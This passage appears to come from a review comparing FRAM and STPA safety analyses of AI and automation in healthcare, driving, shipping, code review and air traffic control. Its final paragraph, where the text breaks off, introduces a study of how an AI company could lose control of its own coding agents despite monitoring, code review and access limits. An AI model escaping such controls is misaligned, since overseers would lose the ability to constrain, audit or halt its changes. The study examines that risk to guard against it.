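The team deliberately did not judge whether any variation was good or bad, and it excluded ordinary failures, such as doing the right thing to the wrong object. This approach made it easier to understand why a nurse might settle for a brief check, but it gives a designer no way to decide which checks to protect. The analysis also leaves out much of what pumps already do well. In *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which includes interviews with 14 nurses, one nurse credits a smart pump with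 catching a dose mistake before the drug reached the patient. A designer who relied only on the FRAM model might preserve nurses' freedom to adjust but give too little weight to a limit that prevents an overdose.

An STPA team could have found the danger of withholding a drug by starting from the harm caused by late treatment. It would list "the system does not release an urgent drug" as an unsafe control action and look for causes. The team would still have to learn that doctors give orders aloud, but one conversation with a nurse could be enough. FRAM users are more likely to notice that the nurse must then get the order in writing, because they trace what each adjustment requires of later functions.

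The same project considered what other methods would reveal about an autonomous pump. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* gives the incomplete prescription as a typical FRAM finding. SHERPA, which breaks a task into steps and looks for human errors, would be more likely to find a label on the wrong syringe. Bowtie analysis, which maps the barriers on either side of a hazard, might reveal that the pump was operating on the false assumption that it had authority to depart from clinical guidelines. STPA should find this too, because such an assumption is a flawed process model in STPA's sense. These are illustrations rather than results, and according to the guidance, the person using a method always affects the outcome of a comparison.

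### Sepsis calls and wound dressings

Two other FRAM studies of healthcare relied more on records or direct observation. McNab and colleagues audited the care of possible sepsis. They selected 50 patients at random from one month's out-of-hours admissions for suspected infection, and eight general practices supplied details of their last ten such admissions.

Telephone staff assigned each out-of-hours patient a time limit of one, two or four hours for a clinician to see them. These limits were not associated with whether the patient later entered hospital with suspected sepsis. One staff member had said their own questions were more helpful than the triage algorithm. The audit cannot show whether this was true, because it did not separate calls in which staff followed the algorithm from calls in which they did not. Still, designers of AI triage tools have reason not to treat either the algorithm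 or the staff's habits as a proven standard.

In *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems*, Stabenow, Jurosch and colleagues (2026) used FRAM to plan a robot that would help change wound dressings. At a Munich hospital, they observed 28 dressing changes after gallbladder and hernia operations. The person treating the wound often has an assistant who opens sterile packages and hands over the contents. A published guide divides the procedure into eight steps, from preparing materials to disposing of waste, but a robot would also need to determine when to help.

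The researchers scanned each item's package to record it, and pressed keyboard keys to record when people communicated. At first they timed how long each person spoke. They learned little about assistance this way, because the carer and patient talked almost constantly and the carer rarely asked the assistant for anything. The researchers then changed the keys to record requests, clarifying questions, waiting and handovers. They found that many handovers happened without speech. The assistant would stand beside the carer with the item ready, and the carer would reach for it.

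A robot that waited for spoken requests would therefore miss many of the cues that a human assistant uses. Carers could ask aloud for every item, but they would have to interrupt their conversations with patients. A medical student, a senior physician and a hygiene expert interviewed for the study supported a robot that takes the initiative, but thought it should offer suggestions rather than corrections. A patient who heard the robot correct a doctor might lose confidence in the doctor for ignoring it. The hygiene expert proposed that the robot go through the necessary items before anyone approached the patient, much as surgical teams pause to confirm the details before an operation.

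Stabenow and colleagues made their FRAM model detailed enough to serve as a partial specification. It includes functions such as "get material" and "open material", lists materials as resources, and shows how often each function was active in each case. For example, they concluded that the robot must be able to prepare several identical dressings in a row to keep pace with the carer. A sample of 28 dressing changes is small for this purpose, because it has a 57% chance of missing a complication that arises in one change in fifty. The researchers have not yet tested whether a robot that follows their model would be a good assistant.

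An STPA team could represent the assistant's cues as feedback, but a team working only from the eight written steps would have no reason to include a carer's outstretched hand. The researchers discovered this gesture by watching, and they could have added it to either an STPA or a FRAM diagram.

### Checking AI-drafted notes

The infusion and wound-dressing models describe work before the planned technology arrived, and the sepsis model includes only an algorithm with fixed questions. The studies below, by other researchers, examine AI tools in everyday use. Like resilience engineering, they look at how people really work, but they don't include FRAM models.

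Ambient scribes are a common example. They record a conversation between a clinician and a patient, transcribe it, and use a language model to draft a clinical note for the clinician to review. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (2026), an evaluation in England, explains that the scribes can also draft referrals, discharge letters and letters to patients, and that some enter information directly into the patient's record. A mistake the clinician misses could therefore reach a specialist, a pharmacist and the patient.

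Draft notes written by AI scribes need considerable checking. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026), a review of the technology, cites one study that found at least one error in 70% of draft notes. In another, scribes omitted or misstated an average of 26.3% of the important clinical details that researchers examined. At the 70% rate, a doctor who saw twenty patients would receive about fourteen drafts with errors and would have to read all twenty to find them. The rate does not measure how much harm the errors could do, since it counts a draft with a trivial slip the same as one with a wrong dose.

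Scribes can still save effort. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (2025) combined data from the record system with a survey of clinicians who used a scribe. They wrote notes more efficiently and found the work less mentally demanding. Some considered the editing of the scribe's notes insignificant, but others gave it as a reason not to use the scribe. The doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* (2025) were also positive about their workload but critical of the notes' length and the editing they needed. Some thought the longer notes might preserve details that a doctor would otherwise have left out.

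Developers intended clinicians to review the drafts, but the burden of checking is harder to plan for because it depends on the clinician, the patient and the quality of each draft. That burden has persisted as more clinics have adopted scribes. In November 2026, *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* still weighed considerable manual editing against savings such as less paperwork after hours.

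Clinicians have also changed how they talk during consultations so that the drafted notes need less editing. A scribe that works from sound does not capture where a patient is pointing, so one clinician quoted in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) says something like "It looks like there's a rash on your right arm". Others describe each part of a physical examination as they perform it, or use standard medical phrases that they want to appear in the note.

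Saying findings aloud during the examination is an approximate adjustment in Hollnagel's sense. The clinician changes how they perform an earlier function (examining the patient) to give a later one (drafting the note) a more precise input. This seems easy and effective, and some patients may like to hear what the doctor is doing. However, clinicians may have to announce a worrying finding before they are ready to explain it, or leave it out and add it to the note by hand later.

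*Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible* (2026) argues that when clinicians compensate for a poorly designed system, their managers may see only that it appears to work. An evaluation that measured only the accuracy of AI-drafted notes could credit the scribe with details it captured because the clinician had learned to say them aloud. A new doctor who did not know to do this could get worse notes from the same software.

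This is close to Leveson's warning about learning from success, which applies to resilience engineers too. They should record what the clinician's workaround compensates for, as well as admire its ingenuity. A FRAM analyst could do this by adding a function called "describe findings aloud" and assuming that it is sometimes skipped. An STPA analyst could find the same weakness by asking how the scribe receives information about anything that makes no sound.

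### Listening in emergency control rooms

Informal cues are also important outside hospitals. The Emergency Medical Retrieval and Transfer Service (EMRTS) sends specialist critical care teams to patients across Wales. Two experienced staff in its control room monitor all the country's emergency calls to find the few patients who would benefit. They send a team to fewer than 1% of calls. For each call, they decide whether to examine the record more closely, whether to listen in or call back for more information, and whether to send a team.

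For EMRTS's *Algorithmic Assist* project, a researcher spent more than 50 hours observing day and night shifts. Staff often told each other about developments without being asked, and anticipated what a colleague would need to know. The service's earlier automated flags had failed, often because they produced too many false alerts. A designer who saw the job as two people each reading a list might try to improve the list and overlook the conversation. If the new tool kept both people busy with their own screens, they might share less and each know less about the calls the other was following.

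To protect patients' privacy, the researcher took notes by hand and stayed too far away to read the screens. This made conversation and movement easier to study than how staff used the information in front of them. The researcher then worked with clinicians to build prototype tools and tested them on simulated call lists. EMRTS reports that such tools could help without undermining staff's control, depending on when and how the advice appeared and whether staff found it trustworthy.

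Ambulance call-takers, who speak directly to the public, depend on informal cues in another way. *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* describes interviews conducted in 2021 with ten call-takers about cardiac arrests, in which the heart stops pumping. The call-takers trusted their standard questions but said they also needed to listen actively, probe for information and use intuition based on experience. Their accounts resemble those of the Scottish telephone staff who asked to hear a patient's breathing.

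An AI program could listen to emergency calls alongside call centre staff and help them recognise cardiac arrests. According to the University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)*, staff fail to recognise at least 25% of cardiac arrests outside hospital, and each minute of delay reduces the chance of survival by 10%. The project aimed to take a program already piloted in Copenhagen and adapt it for the Welsh ambulance service. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and Habli, 2022) describes a plan to study how ambulance staff and others viewed the program's safety. The project team then interviewed healthcare staff to define the conditions in which the program would operate and the safety requirements for the whole service.

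*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021) reports a randomised trial in which a model recognised more cardiac arrests during emergency calls than dispatchers did, but its alerts did not significantly improve the dispatchers' recognition. Fieldwork could help explain such a result. An observer might find that alerts arrive after the dispatcher has decided, or that the dispatcher has heard something that seems to contradict them. These explanations would call for different remedies, and a trial that measured only recognition could not show which was correct.

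The ASSIST team studied the work using the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model, in which researchers consider people, tasks, tools, the organisation, and the physical and external environments. SEIPS overlaps with much of FRAM but does not require an analyst to trace how variation in one function's output affects the next. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviews 22 projects from the research programme that supported ASSIST and concludes that only ASSIST had used a method to understand the wider system of work. This seems to overlook the infusion project, which the same programme funded and which used FRAM for that purpose. Even two projects out of 22 would be very few for a programme about safety.

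Preston and colleagues use a fruit-picking robot to illustrate what the other projects could have gained. Its developers wrote scenarios of how the robot would be used, but did not study how it would interact with people and equipment already on the farm. Developers in another project described their software, which predicts how drivers take back control, as "human-centred". They involved users in evaluating it, but did not study how it would fit into the wider system. Testing a tool with its users is more likely to reveal that a screen is confusing than that the tool will take a nurse away from the bedside.

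### Who does the extra work

In *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs* (2023), eleven nurses discussed how AI might help when one team hands over a surgical patient to another. They said that being with patients helped them detect complications quickly, and that understanding a patient's problems changed which signs they watched for. An AI summary could give the next nurse the main facts without conveying what had made the previous nurse uneasy. Despite their concern, the nurses also saw ways AI could improve handovers.

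New systems can also move work from one person to another without anyone deciding that they should. *The Impact of Digital Transformation on Nursing Professional Experience* (2026), a review of digital systems in general, describes nurses who reconcile information from different programs, repair data, and help patients use technology. Some also complete records afterwards because a system requires it. The review calls this "invisible digital articulation work" and argues that it determines whether a system improves care or shifts its burdens to nurses. The infusion unit had the same problem with a paper system. When the doctor gave an order aloud, the nurse became responsible for following up the prescription.

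A FRAM diagram does not automatically show who takes on this extra work, because its hexagons represent functions, not people. An analyst could easily add the function "correct patient record" without specifying whether a doctor, nurse or clerk will do it. Recording the responsible person beside each function, before and after the change, would make a transfer of work easier to notice. STPA's control structure makes responsibilities more explicit, but an analyst may leave out a clerical task that does not seem to control anything hazardous.

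In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* (2025), staff in one Swedish radiology department said that an AI application had improved diagnostic accuracy and the quality of care, despite difficulties before and during its use. They thought that training, better data, changes to work routines and the involvement of radiologists could help overcome these difficulties. The interviews are good evidence of what a department may need to do to make such a tool useful, but much weaker evidence that diagnoses became more accurate. Testing that would require comparing the diagnoses themselves.

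Nurses also report benefits. *Nurses’ Experiences Using AI in Clinical Practice* (2026), a systematic review, found 17 studies in which nurses said AI made their work better or more effective. Some nurses called it a "safety net" for their decisions. Seeing AI this way may give a nurse the confidence to raise a concern sooner, or may lead the nurse to check less carefully, as DFS's controllers might have done with their altitude warning. Interviews can reveal this view, but researchers would have to observe or measure nurses' checks to learn which effect it has.

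### Measuring frequency and harm

Fieldwork is most useful for discovering how something happens. A designer who learns that doctors give emergency orders aloud can reject a system that always requires a written prescription, even without knowing how common such orders are. But other decisions depend on how often things happen. To decide how easily nurses should be able to override the requirement in an emergency, for example, the hospital would need to know how often they need a drug urgently, how often they would use the override for convenience, and how often a missing prescription leads to the wrong drug or dose. Furniss and colleagues' model does not include these rates.

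A hospital also cannot assume that two units work the same way. Furniss and colleagues compared their findings from an English unit with a Turkish FRAM study of drug administration in neonatal intensive care, which paid more attention to how nurses prepared drugs. The English unit bought many drugs ready-made, so preparation varied less. Furniss and colleagues also point out that some differences between similar studies come from the analysts rather than the hospitals.

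In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026) found eleven studies that compared AI decision support with usual care or with older kinds of software. All eleven had a high, serious or critical risk of bias, and only two had specified in advance which safety outcomes they would measure. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI, overrode it or relied on it.

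These omissions make it hard to connect what fieldworkers observe with what happens to patients. If an AI tool had no effect on patients' health, the clinicians might have ignored good advice, followed bad advice, or already known what the tool told them. Naye and colleagues found more consistent workflow improvements for structured tasks, such as screening and referral, than for complex decisions. A resilience engineer would expect this, because people have less to adjust in structured tasks. But the studies are too few and too weak to strongly support the theory.

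A hospital could collect some of the missing evidence itself. *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine* (2026), a commentary on nurse staffing, recommends measuring how long tasks take before and after introducing an AI system, because nobody can reconstruct the baseline later. It also recommends treating oversight of AI as work that needs staff, and watching for cases in which measured workload falls while the amount of care left undone stays the same or rises. For an ambient scribe, a clinic could time writing, editing and talking to patients separately to see whether the scribe had reduced the doctors' work or only moved it from the keyboard to the consultation.

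## Models of automated driving and autonomous shipping

Designers of automated vehicles often have to judge how traffic will behave with these vehicles before they are on the road. Niklas Grabbe and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich used FRAM to do this. *The Contribution of Automated Driving to Road Traffic Safety* (Grabbe, 2024) brings their studies together in a doctoral thesis, which had Hollnagel among its examiners.

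Grabbe objects to the common argument that automated cars would prevent about 90% of crashes because human error causes about that share. This estimate leaves out any new crashes that automation might cause. It also leaves out the crashes that drivers prevent, and nobody knows how many there are.

### The overtaking model

*Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic* (Grabbe, Gales et al., 2021) models a car overtaking another on a straight rural road in good weather. The speed limit is 100 km/h, and the lead car is travelling at 80 km/h. A third car follows behind, and others approach in the opposite lane at 100 km/h. Rural roads accounted for 58% of Germany's fatal accidents in 2018, and overtaking causes most of the collisions with oncoming vehicles there. The model has two versions, one with a person driving the overtaking car and one with level 4 automation,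 which drives the car under specified conditions without needing a person ready to take over. People drive all the other cars in both versions.

A rough calculation shows how difficult the manoeuvre is. If the overtaking car travels at the speed limit and has to gain 60 metres on the lead car to pass safely, the manoeuvre takes about eleven seconds. In that time, the overtaking car and an oncoming car get 600 metres closer to each other. The driver, or the automation, therefore has to judge the speed and distance of a car more than half a kilometre away.

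The researchers first modelled work-as-imagined from an existing task analysis, which drew on the British Highway Code, driving manuals and observations on the road. To add work-as-done, they put ten drivers in a simulator. The drivers experienced the manoeuvre from each of the four cars, thought aloud, and explained what they would do next whenever the researchers paused the simulation. Seven human factors specialists then reviewed the model. The final version had 285 functions, compared with 38 in the intensive care team's model of infusions. It had 799 couplings, and 75 of its functions were background functions.

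Human and automated drivers have the same functions in the model, such as "observe oncoming traffic", and differ only in how the outputs of those functions vary. The researchers measured human variability by recording 30 people's driving and eye movements in the simulator, but this gave reliable results for only a few functions, mostly physical actions such as staying in lane. For the rest, they asked another 30 drivers to estimate how often they did each thing early, on time, late or not at all, and how precisely they did it.

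The researchers found no suitable public data on automated cars, so they asked twelve specialists, most of them from the German car industry. Six specialists rated each function, choosing the timing and precision they thought most likely. The researchers then treated each option's share of the votes as its frequency. If three specialists expected a car to react on time and three expected it to react late, the modelled car would react late half the time, although none of the six had predicted that. Some of the automation's apparent variability may therefore be disagreement among the specialists.

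The drivers' estimates probably err in the other direction. People who fail to see a hazard often never learn of it, so they cannot include it in their estimates. This could make human perception look more dependable than it is.

### Which functions proved critical

Grabbe and colleagues gave each output a score for timing and another for precision, from 1 for the best result to 5 for the worst, and multiplied the two. For example, a function that is on time in 90% of cases and late in the rest has a timing score of 1.3. If its output is precise in 20% of cases and acceptable in the rest, its precision score is 2.6, and the product is about 3.4. They combined these products with measures of how strongly each function was connected to the others, using weights they chose themselves.

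Based on the highest results, the analysis identified 23 "risk functions" for the human driver and 22 for the automation. Ten were the same for both, including judging whether it was safe to overtake and merging back into the lane.

The human driver's risk functions were mostly actions, and none was perceptual. Among the most critical was keeping a safe distance from the lead car, which varied a lot and affected twelve other functions, nine of them performed by the driver behind. The automation kept its distance and controlled its speed more consistently, but its risk functions were mainly perception and judgement. The most critical was observing oncoming traffic, which affected eleven of the car's other functions. The automation had the higher variability score overall, and the difference was largest while the car was still following and deciding whether to overtake.

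The researchers compared the model's results for human drivers with accident records. Overtaking despite oncoming traffic caused 42% of fatal overtaking accidents on rural roads, overtaking when the traffic situation was unclear caused 19%, and mistakes in rejoining the lane caused 14%. The model weighted judging the opportunity to overtake and merging back appropriately, but it rated observing traffic and assessing road conditions as low risks for people. This kind of mistake is to be expected, because the model relies on drivers to report what they failed to notice.

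### Human adjustments that the automation lacked

In his thesis, Grabbe used the same model to compare five arrangements:

- People drive all the cars.
- Only the overtaking car is automated.
- Only the oncoming car is automated.
- Both of these cars are automated.
- A person and automation share control of the overtaking car.

Variability was lowest with shared control and highest when both cars were automated. It was second lowest when humans drove both cars, and only slightly higher than that when just the oncoming car was automated.

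The model includes many ways drivers help each other. The driver of the lead car can slow down to leave a larger gap for the overtaking car. The driver behind can leave room in case the overtaking driver gives up and drops back. An oncoming driver can notice that someone is in the wrong lane, judge whether they will get back in time, and brake or move towards the edge of the road. In FRAM's terms, each of these adjustments damps the effect of the overtaking driver's mistake.

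Grabbe found that others have much less opportunity to help with the decision to overtake. If the automation misjudges the oncoming traffic at that point, only the overtaking car can correct the mistake before moving out.

These comparisons depend on Grabbe's assumption that automated cars obey the rules but have limited sensor range, react late, and do little to anticipate or compensate for others. He also assumed that people obey the rules less often but adapt better. The results help identify where a car with these weaknesses would disturb traffic, but they are not evidence that automated cars have them.

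### Dividing the driving

Grabbe and colleagues recommended against automating the whole overtaking manoeuvre with the technology of the time. They proposed leaving most perception and judgement to the person, including the decision to overtake, and giving the automation most of the physical control. The person and the automation would perform 12% of the functions together.

In the thesis, Grabbe adds recommendations for the other cars. Automation could stop the lead car from speeding up while another car passes it, keep a gap open in front of the car behind, and make the oncoming car brake or move aside in an emergency. The overtaking driver could also have a display that marks on the road where the pass would end. Grabbe points out that the display would not show whether an oncoming car leaves enough time to pass.

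He also suggests testing the automation's risk functions first, since a car that fails those tests would not need further tests. This could save a lot of test driving. But a car that passes would still need wider testing, because the list of risk functions depends on the specialists' opinions.

Sharing control has its own dangers. In the simplest version, the person follows the lead car, the automation moves out, the person passes and the automation merges back, which would mean three transfers of control in little more than eleven seconds. Grabbe and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the work too finely could confuse drivers or lose information between the person and the automation, and they would prefer a system that adapts to the situation. The score for shared control does not account for these dangers, because they kept the same functions and couplings as before. They had also assigned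 functions largely according to whether the person or the automation varied less, so the combination was likely to score well.

The Munich group compared STAMP with FRAM only in theory before choosing FRAM, and did not report an STPA of overtaking. An STPA team would probably find the automation's most critical weakness quickly, without needing to model 285 functions. It would list "the car moves out when an oncoming vehicle is too close" as an unsafe control action, and limited sensor range would be an obvious cause. But the team might overlook the help other drivers give unless it included them in the control structure.

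### The 2018 Uber collision and driverless cars now

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to a collision in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car in autonomous mode hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car was travelling at 39 mph, and the operator looked up about half a second before the impact, when the car was less than nine metres away.

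Uber's engineers had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking because false alarms could make the ride erratic. The operator was alone on an eight-hour shift. Her job was to watch the road, be ready to take over, and record anything of interest on a tablet in the centre console. Police alleged that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked down 204 times in 11.8 miles. She disputed the streaming allegation.

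The researchers recommended AcciMap, which Rasmussen developed to chart the decisions that contribute to an accident at every level from equipment to government. Their AcciMap showed 39 decisions, actions and events, including the lack of national standards for testing automated cars. They made recommendations at each level, such as putting two people in every test car and leaving its safety systems on.

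In the comparison, FRAM met three of Rasmussen's seven principles of how accidents happen, the fewest of any method, while AcciMap met six. The researchers noted that AcciMap's high score was unsurprising because Rasmussen developed both the method and the principles. The RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019) describes the comparison as a matter of expert judgement. The scores therefore mostly measure how well each method fits one theory of accidents. In their discussion, Stanton and colleagues do not credit FRAM with identifying any cause that the other methods missed.

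FRAM would probably be most useful for studying how operators normally did this job. Someone who supervises a car that rarely needs help may gradually look away more often, and Uber's operators already had to look down to use the tablet. To find out whether this operator was unusual, an investigator would need recordings of her colleagues on uneventful shifts. If they also looked down often, replacing one operator would not have solved the problem.

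The eight methods included CAST, the STAMP-based method for analysing accidents, but not STPA. An STPA done before the tests could have identified the main danger from the design alone. "The car does not brake for a pedestrian" is a clear unsafe control action, and switching off the emergency braking left the car dependent on an operator who also had other tasks.

Driverless cars have improved greatly since these studies. Grabbe cites an analysis by Banerjee and colleagues of road tests in California from 2014 to 2017, in which automated cars had 15 to 22 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers. Waymo, which carries passengers without a safety driver in cities such as Phoenix and San Francisco, has since published comparisons in which its cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers. These comparisons are evidence against a general claim that full automation is more dangerous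 than human driving, but they do not measure overtaking on rural roads separately. An average can also hide unusual situations that the cars handle worse than people would.

### Remote control and ships

People could stay involved by supervising vehicles remotely, but Grabbe doubts that remote operators could share control during overtaking. Under current plans, they would step in only after a vehicle had reached a safe state or had asked for help well in advance. To help continuously, they would have to overcome connection delays and a weaker awareness of the vehicle's surroundings.

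The Munich group has continued to study the problem. In *The work organization in teleoperated driving*, Grabbe and Brettschneider consider it as a question of human reliability and the wider work system. Brettschneider also used FRAM to analyse remote driving for his master's thesis. In *Safety Engineering in Design of Autonomous Public Transportation Systems*, Laarni and Väätänen (2023) describe using FRAM to help develop and define an autonomous tram system.

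Shipping is one of FRAM's main fields of application, according to Grabbe and colleagues. Controlling a ship from shore raises questions similar to those raised by remote driving, but none of the studies above examined an uncrewed ship, so the following example is only an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose a company runs three small cargo ships along a coast and wants one person ashore to supervise all of them. An officer on board may hear a change in the engine, feel an unusual vibration or smell something burning, and can send someone to look before any alarm goes off. The written procedures may mention none of this, so a designer working from them might give the operator ashore a chart, camera images and engine alarms, but no sound from the engine room and nobody to send. An analyst could reduce this risk by sailing with the crews before the change and asking what first makes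 them suspect trouble.

More than one of the three ships could also need the operator's attention at the same time. Suppose that in calm weather each ship needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more would then need help at once less than 1% of the time. In a storm that affects the whole coast, each might need help half the time, and two or more would need it at once half the time. A company that tested the control centre only in calm weather would badly underestimate how many operators it needed.

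In FRAM, the weather would be a background function coupled to the work on all three ships, and the operator would be a resource the ships share. An STPA team could reach the same conclusion by starting from the unsafe control action "the operator does not order a turn in time" and asking what else the operator might be doing. Either team could then check its analysis in a simulator by having experienced officers control two or three ships in bad weather and measuring how late their orders were.

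### What a model of future work can establish

Even a model built on uncertain data can show designers what a new system depends on. Grabbe's work shows that safe overtaking may depend on how the oncoming driver reacts, which a test of the overtaking car alone could miss. It also suggests specific measurements, such as how far away an automated car detects oncoming traffic and how often it does so too late.

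The model cannot predict how often accidents will happen, because its scores have no unit and do not translate into collisions per million kilometres. A higher variability score for automation therefore does not mean that automated cars would crash more often.

Changes in people's behaviour are also hard to model in advance. Grabbe gives the example of better brakes, which led some drivers to go faster because they knew they could stop sooner. Similarly, if automated cars always braked for anyone in the wrong lane, some drivers might learn to overtake with smaller gaps. The model would not show this unless the analyst had thought to include it. Grabbe expects new functions and couplings to appear when people and automation drive together, but he kept the existing ones in all five of his arrangements.

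He judged the results of these arrangements partly by their plausibility, which he also took as further support for the model. This is weak support, because his assumptions about automated cars shaped both the results and his expectations. In a separate simulator test, the model had only limited ability to predict how drivers' performance would change.

A model is easier to check when the work it describes already exists, even if that work is rare, as in a trial of a remotely operated ship. Researchers can watch the trial, interview the operators and compare the model with recordings. But they may learn little about a busy winter service from a few calm voyages with specially chosen staff.

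In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) suggest that developers of autonomous vehicles combine STPA with a FRAM analysis of variability. The developers would start with the whole transport service, including roadside sensors and cloud systems, and then assign requirements to each part. For the overtaking car, STPA could supply the requirement not to move out unless there is enough time to pass. FRAM could help identify which reactions from other drivers the designers are relying on when they decide how much time is enough.

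## Forecasts of how AI will change existing work

Grabbe kept the same functions and couplings in his model whether a person or a computer was driving. This rarely works for a control room or software team adopting AI, because the new tool changes who does what and what information they have. Analysts instead use FRAM to compare today's work with the work people would do after the change. *Design Analysis*, a page on the FRAM website, suggests looking for places where a change would shift demands onto someone else, create new couplings or remove people's capacity to adapt, without claiming to predict every future situation. In *System Hazard Analysis of a Complex Socio-technical System*, Frost (2014) modified FRAM so that engineers could use it within an ordinary hazard analysis.

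### Modelling the work before and after

A forecast of this kind has five steps. The analyst models today's work, adds the AI function, traces how the couplings change, varies the new function within its normal range, and decides what to monitor. The model of code review in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* is a small example of the first three steps.

In the model of current work, programmers write code, reviewers check all of it, and a quality control team reads the reviewers' reports and advises them on what to look for. In FRAM's terms, the source code is an input to reviewing, the reports are an input to quality control, and the advice is a control on later reviews.

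This first step depends on information from the people who do the work. When Hollnagel assessed the merger at the Swedish nuclear plant, his documents named several kinds of planning but did not describe what the planners did. He could model only two functions, planning and training, and could not say exactly where a late or mistaken plan would cause trouble. He also had to estimate future working conditions, and took his "inadequate" ratings from the plant's own assessment, which had already listed 23 risks. He rated the period just after the merger, when he expected the risks to be greatest.

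The second code-review model adds the automatic style checker, which scans the source code and reports "code smells" (signs of poor structure). The quality control team watches these reports and requests a review of any code that looks suspicious.

A new machine often creates new work for people, which the analyst should also add to the model. Macchi and colleagues needed four functions to represent the German altitude warning, and the machine performed only one, generating the alert. People had to switch on alert transmission and define the areas and aircraft codes for which the system would suppress alerts. The requirements document had described a system that would normally run in the background without disturbing controllers.

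Analysts can also use FRAM earlier, to help decide what the AI should do. In *Up-skilling human expertise with AI*, Zinsli, Hamouche and Wäfler replaced two of FRAM's six aspects, preconditions and resources, with working knowledge and information. They held five two-hour interviews about a dispatching scenario. Experts tried to understand a situation before looking for a solution, while novices relied more on formal procedures. The researchers therefore recommend AI that gives novices guidance and past examples, and gives experts counterarguments instead of advice. This is a reasonable starting point for a design, but five interviews cannot establish that dispatchers would work better with such a tool. Zinsli and colleagues say the method needs testing in more settings.

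The most important change to code review is in its couplings. Before the change, finished code led to a review, whereas afterwards a request from the quality control team is a precondition for one. The paper presents this as an advantage because programmers no longer wait for a reviewer to be free. But a serious fault in tidy code may never reach a reviewer. The quality control team may also learn less, because any reports it still receives from reviewers will be about code that already looked suspicious.

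The next step is to consider how the new function's output could vary. A style checker with fixed rules varies little, but a team might instead use a language model to choose which code needs review, and its output may vary more. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) offers useful questions for this step, such as whether the same input always gives the same output, and how much a slight change in input changes the output. Its method looks for ways an interaction can fail, whereas FRAM starts from ordinary variation. In the paper's invented example, an AI program recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. If the recommendations are hard to understand, the controller may start to ignore them or follow them without understanding them.

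A hypothetical example from code review shows how an ordinary change in working practice can do harm. Suppose programmers submit 200 code changes a week, ten of which contain a serious fault, and reviewers who read everything find six of the faults. The team then introduces an AI checker that flags 50 changes, including seven of the faulty ones. The reviewers read only those, with more time for each, and still find six faults. Later, the programmers start using an AI tool that writes tidier code. The checker still flags 50 changes a week, but these include only four of the ten faulty ones, so the reviewers can find at most four faults. A manager who sees them finding fewer faults may think the code has improved.

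This affects the last step, deciding what to monitor. The team could review a random 15 of the 150 unflagged changes each week. Even if the reviewers missed nothing, over ten weeks of reviews they would expect to find about three faults if the programmers had kept their old tools and about six with the new ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A quicker test would be to plant faults in copies of 50 recent changes and run the checker on them. It would flag 35 at the old rate and 20 at the new one. The test needs recent changes because older, untidier code might not reveal the problem.

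A forecast may also leave out functions that the new work will need. The same workshop paper models a system in which academics bid for the papers they want to review. When the researchers wrote a formal specification of the software, they found that reviewers would need to view their bids and that the conference chair would need to view proposed assignments, so they added both functions to the FRAM diagram. They expect to go back and forth between diagram and specification in this way.

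### Air traffic control in 2035 and 2050

Ferreira and Cañas (2019), in *Assessing operational impacts of automation using functional resonance analysis method*, applied a similar procedure to a much larger change, the automation of air traffic control. Starting from current operations, they built a model with 19 functions, and specialists checked that the functions were realistic. They then ran the model under two scenarios from AUTOPACE, a European research project. In the 2035 scenario, automation proposes solutions to traffic problems and the controller chooses one. In the 2050 scenario, automation also makes the decisions, and the controller supervises and steps in if the automation fails.

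Eleven functions that controllers perform in the 2035 scenario pass to automation in the 2050 scenario, including evaluating solutions, issuing instructions and coordinating with other controllers. The way controllers get information also changes. In 2035, they still learn about the traffic by watching it as they work, but in 2050 they receive updated traffic information along with a solution that the automation has already chosen, without seeing how it chose. Ferreira and Cañas expect the controller's picture of the traffic to come from a different moment than the data behind the automation's decision, which would make it hard to judge whether the decision was sound.

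They also examined what would happen if parts of the automation failed. When the system that detects and resolves conflicts between aircraft fails, the controller has to find solutions while the traffic keeps moving. In their instantiation, the controller surveys the traffic three times and makes two decisions to resolve one conflict. Other automated functions would then have to work with a person's solutions, which might arrive later and vary more than a computer's. Each automated function must therefore be able to accept input from a controller when the function that normally supplies it has failed, a requirement that designers could easily miss.

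An STPA team would probably find the information problem, since a controller's outdated process model is a standard cause of unsafe control actions. FRAM made it easier to see how much work would return to the controller after a failure, and in what order. The forecast depends on whether future automation resembles the project's scenarios. It also leaves out the effects of boredom and overload on controllers, which the project studied separately.

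### Coding agents inside an AI company

AI companies already use their own models as coding agents. Carlucci and colleagues analysed how such a company could lose control, meaning that people could no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt changes made with AI in time to prevent serious harm. They modelled a generic company using laws, research on AI control, and documents from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They assumed that the company already had automated monitoring, human code review and limits on what agents could access.

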